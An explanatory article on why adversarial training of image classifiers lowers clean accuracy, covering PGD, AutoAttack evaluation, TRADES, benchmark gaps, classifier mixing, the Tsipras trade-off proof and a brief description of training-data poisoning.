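# Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and how poisoned training data shifts the balance

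## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to give an image the same label after small, deliberately chosen changes. Standard training uses the original images, whereas at every step of adversarial training a program alters each image to raise the neural network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered copy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still count the method among the most effective defences against such changes, but they note the longstanding drawback that networks trained this way often label unaltered images less accurately.

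Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Some think the trade-off is inherent in the data, because many of the features that make a picture easy to label are ones that a tiny change can reverse (non-robust features). Others think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust but current training methods fail to find it, or that the training sets are too small. Experiments with slightly altered training images are also relevant, because the alterations can change both clean and robust accuracy, and not always in the same direction.

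### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary image but that the classifier gets wrong. To make "very close" precise, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation, and requires the size of δ to stay within a fixed budget ε. The definition also has to specify how size is measured, usually by one of two measures.

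The ℓ∞ measure (read "ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the image. A digital colour picture usually stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255, and classifiers commonly divide these by 255 before using them. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows each number to change by at most 8 levels. A red value of 128, for example, can become anything from 120 to 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The limit applies to each number separately, so an attacker can change every number in the image by the full 8 levels. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels square and so contains 3,072 numbers.

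The ℓ2 measure is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change only one number by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 levels each. Changing every number by 8 levels would give a length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models, accordingly calls the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the weaker threat.

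*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's reference leaderboard, set budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, a much larger collection. These values came from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same after any permitted change. Croce and colleagues also grant that resisting such changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A real-world attacker might rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object.

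Zhao gives the simplest calculation of why a change of 8 levels matters. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds the results, and decides by the total. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each number up or down by up to ε, depending on the sign of its weight, so the most the total can shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01, changing one number by 8/255 shifts the total by 0.0003. Changing every number by that amount, with all the changes pushing the total the same way, shifts it by 0.96, which can outweigh the evidence in the picture.

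### Two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs each image, within the test budget, to cause an error. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and 60 of those stay correct under attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Both are shares of all 100 images, so the 10 that the model misclassified without an attack also count as errors in robust accuracy.

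Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted perturbations include no change at all, so any image the model mislabels unaltered also counts as a robust error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) shows that robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. Natural error covers mistakes on unaltered images, while boundary error covers images that the model labels correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes. In the example, natural error is 10 and boundary error is 30, so robust error is 40.

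Because robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, a model that reduced its natural error without changing its boundary error would improve both clean and robust accuracy. Any trade-off between them must therefore come from the data, the training method or the network, not from the definitions.

### The two objectives and one training step

Training means adjusting a network's parameters, written θ, to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the network gives image x a low probability of having its correct label y. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set the two goals side by side. Standard training looks for

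minimum over θ of the average of L(θ, x, y),

and adversarial training looks for

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where Δ is the set of perturbations within the training budget. The only difference is the inner maximum. The network has to do well on the worst version of each image, and which version is worst depends on the network's current parameters, so the answer changes as training goes on.

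Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For CIFAR-10, they used a perturbation budget of 8 pixel levels and seven steps of 2 levels each, and current work still uses a similar recipe.

In one training step, the program draws a batch of images and adds random noise to each, within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's numbers, which shows whether raising each number would raise or lower the loss. Using only the gradient's sign, it moves every number 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. It moves any number that is now more than 8 levels from its original value back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name. In symbols, each update replaces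 x with Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where α is the step size and Π the projection.

If the noise moves the red value from 128 to 131, and raising it further keeps raising the loss, the program changes it to 133, then 135, then 137, which is out of bounds and so becomes 136. The value stays at 136 unless the sign of its gradient flips, which can happen because all the other numbers have changed too. After seven rounds, the program holds the altered images fixed, pairs them with their correct labels, and makes one ordinary update of θ to lower the loss on them. The next batch starts from unaltered images and new noise.

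Theory and experiment both give this method some support. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that the gradient computed at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the worst-case loss, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet its conditions exactly. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

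Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step instead of seven small ones. At large budgets, those networks resisted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The longer search slows training, and Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than standard training. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still use a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255.

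### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst perturbation of each image. Finding that perturbation is generally computationally intractable at test time too, so researchers measure accuracy under a particular attack instead. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed a perturbation that would work. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

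Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, even for a sound defence. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Under the same perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

On less sound defences the gap can be very large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which has to be chosen by hand and strongly affects the result. The second is the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They demonstrated this on a published network by dividing its output scores by a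 constant, which restored the gradients without changing any of the network's decisions. PGD then gave a much more accurate figure. This failure is known as gradient masking: the network is still vulnerable, but its gradients don't lead the attack to its weaknesses.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Two are versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect.
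- A third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and watches the network's output scores.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein used these attacks to test 49 published models without random components, and in all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model with a clean accuracy of 92.8% had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which fell to 26.9%. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for networks trained against PGD but poorly for many others.

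AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose developers reported 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%. The clue that the estimate was still too high was that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had beaten the gradient-based attacks. This should not happen when gradients are informative, and AutoAttack now prints a warning when it does. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting clean and robust accuracy together as standard practice, and stresses how much the robust figure depends on the attack's settings. A robust accuracy figure means little without a named attack and budget, and an improvement of a few points under plain PGD deserves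 some suspicion.

### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

People use "improving the trade-off" in two senses that are easily confused. If we plot each trained model by its clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the best points for a given network, dataset and training method form a curve called the frontier. A developer can move along the frontier, gaining one accuracy and losing the other. The whole frontier can also shift, so that both accuracies rise or both fall.

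Zhang and colleagues built a method, TRADES, that makes movement along the curve a matter of one setting. Its objective has two terms. One is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The other penalises any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on the worst nearby version, and a weight, 1/λ, sets how much that penalty counts. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a budget of about 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

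| Weight on the robustness term (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

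More training data can move the curve outward. In Croce and Hein's tests, a TRADES model scored 84.9% clean and 53.1% robust, while a model trained with extra images scored 89.7% and 59.5%. The two networks may differ in other ways, but no weight in the table above would raise both accuracies at once. Using a very small network can move the curve inward. When Mądry and colleagues trained such networks against PGD, they learned to give every image the same label, although standard training made them accurate. *Robust Alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that seek a better balance from the goal of raising both accuracies together.

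A single pair of clean and robust accuracies is not always enough to distinguish movement along the curve from movement inside it. Suppose a change to the training procedure takes the network in the table from 85% clean and 48% robust accuracy to 87% clean and 35% robust. Clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls, as they would along the curve, but the table shows that the same network can keep nearly 45% robust accuracy at 87% clean. Movement along the curve therefore explains only about 3 of the 13 points of robust accuracy lost. The model lost the other 10 or so by also moving inside the curve.

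### Altering the training data

So far the attacker has acted only at test time, on a finished model. In data poisoning, someone alters the training data before training begins. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, study a poisoner who can change every training image slightly, within a limit called the poison budget, but leaves all the labels correct. They give the example of an organisation that releases internal data for others to assess but wants to keep competitors from building a robust model with it. The developer unknowingly trains on the altered images, and the test images are not poisoned.

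An availability poison is meant to lower the trained model's clean accuracy, and a stability attack is meant to lower the robust accuracy of a model that the developer trains adversarially. The poisoner chooses the perturbations once, before training, whereas adversarial training uses PGD to compute new ones at every training step against the current network. An experiment on poisoned data can therefore involve three budgets: the poisoner's, the one inside adversarial training (which Tao and colleagues call the defence budget) and the test-time attacker's. These are often equal but don't have to be.

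## How much clean accuracy is lost, and how training settings change it

Measuring how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images requires the clean accuracy of a robust network and that of the same network after standard training. Papers on robustness usually report only the first, so Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply the second. It covers all 186 models that RobustBench listed in four tracks, each defined by a dataset and a test budget. For each model, the gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a standard ("vanilla") model.

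The size of the gap depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, but the networks that reach such scores often have a different design from the ones robustness researchers use. Bunzel therefore also looked up by hand the published standard accuracy of each robust model's architecture (its arrangement of layers). The resulting architecture-matched gap comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found a published figure for the exact architecture of 90 models and used a related architecture as a proxy for another 94.

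The table below gives all gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, sorted into 100 classes instead of ten.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Architecture-matched gap | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
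| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Standard networks make so few mistakes on CIFAR-10 that a gap of 7.6 points means the average robust model mislabels more than twice as many unaltered photographs as a standard network of the same design.

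### Problems with the baselines

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high, because some of the gaps behind it seem to have been calculated from a CIFAR-10 accuracy. Many robust models are WideResNets, whose names give the depth and then the width. Nobody had published a standard accuracy for the large WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used that of WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel seems to have used the same number for CIFAR-100 models. One has a clean accuracy of 75.13% and a reported gap of 20.21 points, another has 60.86% and a gap of 34.48, and both pairs add up to exactly 95.34%. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

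Six of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench are single WideResNet-70-16 networks, five plain and one modified after training. Using 80.75% as the baseline for those six would lower the average gap to about 15 points, close to the 14.0 for exact matches. At either value, CIFAR-100 still has by far the largest gap of any track.

The CIFAR-10 baselines have smaller problems, which could make the gap look too large or too small. Bunzel's figure for a standard WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, from the paper that introduced the architecture, but the standard copy on RobustBench scores 94.78%. Using that copy would shrink the gap by 1.2 points for every robust model of that design. WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than its proxy and might well do better under standard training, which would widen the gap. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track also had training data beyond the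 usual set, an advantage their baselines lacked.

Two robust models beat their matched baselines. One, in the ℓ2 track, was ahead by 0.40 points, probably because its baseline was a proxy. Among the exact matches in that track, every robust model trails by at least 0.84 points. The other, an ImageNet model, was ahead by 0.39 points.

The averages also include some failed defences. Five of the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have a robust accuracy below 10% under the best known attack, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Leaving them out would only lower the average clean accuracy from 87.5% to 87.4%.

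### The most robust models

The CIFAR-10 model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in VanillaBench's ℓ∞ track has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) produced it with MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. They insert operators that flatten small variations in the network's internal features around their average. They hope this will greatly weaken attacks while barely reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

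But 75.28% overstates the model's robustness. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues accept evaluations from outside researchers and list each model's best known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack result. An attack that computes gradients through a smooth approximation of the inserted operators lowered this model's figure to 73.10%. That puts it second on RobustBench, behind the unmodified network, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

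The same thing happened to two other MeanSparse models. One had 72.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 68.94% once the attack accounted for the modification, compared with 71.07% for the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 42.25% with the MeanSparse operators and 42.66% without them. In all three pairs, the modified network had slightly lower clean accuracy, and slightly lower robust accuracy when the attack accounted for the modification. The top ImageNet model in VanillaBench is also a MeanSparse network, with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its robust figure may also be too high.

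The newest entries in the CIFAR rankings date from 2024. Clean and robust accuracy mostly fall together going down the CIFAR-10 list. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues improved on both. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, about 6 points above the average for the track. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off because the models differ in size and training data as well as in method, and larger networks and more data can improve both kinds of accuracy. For example, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 paper on very large training runs, raised the ImageNet record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.4 points. The loss of clean accuracy shows up only when a robust network is compared with a similar standard one. Even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best standard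 model by an average of 5.85 points in clean accuracy.

### The training budget

After selecting a network and a dataset, a developer can still choose how much clean accuracy to give up, for example by changing the training budget.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which each input is a number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into equal stripes, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. Each stripe is as wide as the budget, so an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere scores 50% on both.

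In this example, clean and robust accuracy conflict once the budget ε exceeds a quarter of the stripe width w. For budgets below w/2, the classifier that follows the stripes fails under attack only on inputs within ε of an edge, so its robust accuracy is 1 − 2ε/w. When ε is a tenth of the stripe width, that is 80%, and the accurate classifier is also the more robust one. At a quarter of the width, it is 50%, the same as the constant answer. Beyond that point, a method that optimizes only robust accuracy will produce the constant answer and lose half of its clean accuracy. Photographs are unlikely to have a single threshold like this, since some are much closer to another class than others. A larger budget would put more of them within reach of a wrong label.

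Results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Croce and colleagues list two WideResNet-70-16 networks from one 2023 paper, both trained with the same general recipe. The network trained against an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 95.54%, while the one trained against the stronger ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 93.25%. The budgets are measured in different norms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of budget size, but VanillaBench's averages differ in the same direction.

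At very large budgets, adversarial training gives little robustness in return for the lost clean accuracy. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small network, PreActResNet-18, trained with ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls from 47.0% at a budget of 8/255 to 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

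Adversarial training with very small perturbation budgets can raise clean accuracy instead of lowering it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) cites a method called AdvProp, which combines small perturbations with a suitable form of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values. AdvProp improved accuracy on unaltered images, but its developers aimed only for clean accuracy and did not measure robustness, so it's unclear whether robustness improved too.

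### The weight on robustness in TRADES

A developer can also keep the budget fixed and change the weight on robustness in TRADES. The TRADES objective comes from splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error.

The division follows from sorting the images on which an attacker succeeds. Take a problem with two classes, Y = +1 and Y = −1, and a network that gives each image X a score f(X) and answers with the sign of that score. The answer is correct when f(X)·Y is positive. An attacker succeeds if some image X′ within the budget has f(X′)·Y ≤ 0, which can happen in two ways:

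- f(X)·Y ≤ 0 already, so the network is wrong without any attack. The share of such images is the natural error.
- f(X)·Y > 0, but the score reaches zero or changes sign somewhere within the budget. The share of such images is the boundary error.

Every successful attack belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the two shares add up to the robust error.

Training cannot minimise these shares directly, because an image counts as either right or wrong and a small change in the parameters usually changes neither. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a smooth loss φ, which is large when its argument is negative and small when it is positive. TRADES looks for

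minimum over f of the average of [ φ(f(X)·Y) + maximum over X′ of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ].

The second term compares two of the network's outputs and doesn't use the label Y, so a network can make it small with outputs that agree but are wrong. In the stripes example, a very small λ (a heavy weight on robustness) leads to the constant answer, and a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes.

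Without a label, the PGD search also needs a small change. At the original image, the two answers are identical, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. The program adds a little random noise to the image first to give the search a direction.

Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at two values of the weight, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The robust accuracies below are measured against a 20-step PGD attack, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

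| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 6 cuts boundary error by about 11 points and adds nearly 4 points of natural error, so robust accuracy rises by 7.5 points. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 changes robust accuracy by less than a quarter of a point. AutoAttack has a larger effect, lowering the robust accuracy of the network with weight 6 to 53.08%, according to RobustBench.

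The same experiments measure the loss more directly than VanillaBench can, because one team trained the same architecture with and without adversarial training. With standard training, the WideResNet-34-10 had a clean accuracy of 95.29%. TRADES therefore lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points at a weight of 1 and 10.4 points at a weight of 6, and Bunzel's average of 7.6 lies between the two. Even for one network, the loss depends on how much robustness the developer asked for.

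The loss also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Over the same range of weights, their small CIFAR-10 network lost almost 10 points of clean accuracy. They suggest the difference arises because MNIST is an easier problem.

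### Combining a robust and a standard classifier

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines two trained networks, one robust and one standard, without changing how either is trained. It multiplies the robust network's class probabilities by α and the standard network's by 1 − α, with α at least one half, then adds the results and chooses the class with the highest total.

The combination works because robust networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found that a robust network's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities, is larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, even when the correct answers come from attacked images and the wrong ones from clean images. Standard networks do not have this property, and under attack they often give a wrong answer with near certainty.

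Suppose α is 0.75 and the image shows a cat. Without an attack, the robust network might give "dog" a probability of 0.45 and "cat" 0.40, while the standard network gives "cat" a probability of 1. The weighted totals are 0.55 for "cat" and about 0.34 for "dog", so the combined prediction is correct despite the robust network's mistake. Now suppose an attacker alters another picture of a cat so that the standard network gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, the totals are about 0.53 for "cat" and 0.40 for "dog", so the combined prediction is still correct.

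The standard network can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class's score, so the combined prediction stays correct whenever the robust network is correct with a margin of at least (1 − α)/α throughout the perturbation budget. With α = 0.75, this threshold is one third.

MixedNUTS improves on simple mixing by enlarging the robust network's large margins and shrinking its small ones. It standardises the network's raw scores, pushes the low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power, which almost never changes the network's top choice. The transformation has three adjustable numbers. A search tries 512 combinations of them, calculating α for each, and picks the one that lets the standard network correct the most mistakes while keeping a chosen share of the robust network's successes under attack. For the two CIFAR datasets, that share was 98.5%.

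On CIFAR-100, the mixture raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points, from 75.22% to 83.08%, and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.87 points, to just under 42%. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 95.19%, up from 93.27% for the robust network alone, and its robust accuracy was 69.71%, down from 71.07%. On ImageNet, it cut errors on clean images by about 12% and increased errors under attack by 2.6%.

Part of the gain on clean images comes from the standard networks that Bai and colleagues chose, which were strong and had learned from extra data. Comparing the mixture with the robust network alone is therefore not a comparison on equal data. A separate test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images avoids this problem. In it, they mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one with standard training and one trained by TRADES at a weight of 6, and compared the mixture with TRADES networks trained at intermediate weights.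 The mixture gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy. A larger TRADES network that matched the mixture's size did no better than the original, though Bai and colleagues suspect that its training schedule did not suit its size.

The mixture's measured robustness may also be overstated, because the mixture is hard to attack. MixedNUTS replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest, which leaves gradient-based attacks no gradient to follow through this step. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around this. For the CIFAR-10 mixture, RobustBench lists 70.08% robust accuracy under ordinary AutoAttack and 69.71% under the adapted version, a much smaller drop than for the MeanSparse models.

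Running two networks takes more computation than running the robust network alone, at least 25% more in the cases Bai and colleagues measured. But the developer can change the balance at any time by repeating the search with a different target, which takes seconds on a laptop once the attack results are saved. With TRADES, each new weight requires a new training run.

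## The view that the data force a choice

Nearly all the robust networks above are less accurate on clean images than similar standard networks, and changing the training settings mostly changes the size of the gap. One explanation is that no training method could avoid it. On this view, an attacker can reverse some of the patterns that help identify a clean image while staying within the test budget, so a classifier must either use those patterns and be open to attack or ignore them and lose information. Tsipras and colleagues formalized this argument in a small mathematical model and proved that no classifier in it can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

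### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea behind that model into general definitions. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object is. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

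A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ.

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how well the feature tracks the label. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still tracks the label after the worst permitted perturbation:

average of [ minimum over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but its average under attack is negative. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3. If an attacker with a small budget can lower it by 0.1 on every image, the feature is still robustly useful, with γ = 0.2. If an attacker with a larger budget can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2, so the same feature is non-robust and tends to point to the wrong class.

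Standard training selects features only by how well they predict the label. It doesn't give ears and tails priority over other patterns that predict the label equally well, so it will use fragile patterns wherever they help. Adversarial training computes the loss after the perturbation, so relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them. For example, the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, non-robust one can count as useful and non-robust, even though the non-robust part carries no information about the label. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. The argument for a forced choice depends on non-robust features that carry information of their own, which Tsipras and colleagues build into their model.

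### A distribution with one strong feature and many weak ones

In this model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- The other d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features divides the noise by 100, so the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

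An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked data.

The table shows the accuracy of both classifiers under several test budgets.

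| Test budget | Average of the weak features | First feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Averaging is the better rule for both clean and robust accuracy up to a budget of about 0.014. The two accuracies conflict only when the budget is large enough, as in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues.

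The attacker changes each of 10,000 features by 0.06, which is small compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. Together, these changes have a Euclidean length of 6, which is also the distance between the centres of the two classes on the weak features alone. The attack therefore moves a typical input from one class to the other.

Combining the features doesn't avoid the trade-off. The rule with the highest possible clean accuracy weights x₁ and the weak features by how much evidence each provides. It reaches 99.95% accuracy on unaltered inputs but only about 0.6% under the attack.

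### Why high clean accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this problem. If the test budget is at least 2η and a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. The proof uses one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst attack, so it can't be higher than accuracy under this one.

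1. After the attack, the weak features have mean −ηy. They look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one.
2. Call an input "agreeing" if x₁ and the weak features point to the same class, and "conflicting" if they point to different classes. The class that the weak features point to is the one whose distribution they follow. On unaltered inputs this is always the true class, so a share p of unaltered inputs are agreeing and a share 1 − p are conflicting.
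3. Let A be the share of agreeing inputs on which the classifier gives the answer that neither x₁ nor the weak features point to. Let C be the share of conflicting inputs on which it sides with x₁. On unaltered inputs both are mistakes, so the clean error is pA + (1 − p)C.
4. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class. Agreeing inputs become conflicting ones on which x₁ is right, so the classifier gets a share C of them right. Conflicting inputs become agreeing ones on which everything points to the wrong class, so it gets a share A right. Accuracy under attack is pC + (1 − p)A.
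5. The clean error is at most δ. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pC ≤ pδ/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. That accuracy is therefore at most pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. Classifiers with higher clean accuracy can also come close to their limits. For example, one that randomly uses the average of the weak features 82% of the time and x₁ the rest has 99% clean accuracy and about 17% robust accuracy.

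The tradeoff is so steep because of the inputs on which x₁ and the weak features disagree. To do better than 95% on unaltered data, a classifier has to get some of the unusual 5% right, which means following the weak features when they disagree with x₁. But under attack, they disagree on 95% of inputs, and x₁ is right on those. The classifier has no way to distinguish an altered ordinary example from an unaltered unusual one.

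The proof doesn't depend on the size of the network, the training method or the amount of data. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier either, so one perturbation works against every highly accurate classifier for this data. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this may be why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

### How adversarial training discards weak features

The theorem limits what any classifier can achieve. For a linear classifier, a short calculation also shows how adversarial training changes the weights.

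As in Zhao's calculation, an attacker with budget ε can use a feature with weight wᵢ to lower the score for the true label by ε·|wᵢ|. If μ and w are positive, a feature with mean μy and weight w adds wμ to that score on average when there is no attack. An attack reduces this to w(μ − ε), in effect subtracting the training budget from the feature's mean.

If μ is greater than ε, the feature still helps, though less than before. If μ is smaller than ε, a positive weight lowers the correct score on average and adds noise. A negative weight is worse, because it contributes −|w|(μ + ε), so the best weight is zero.

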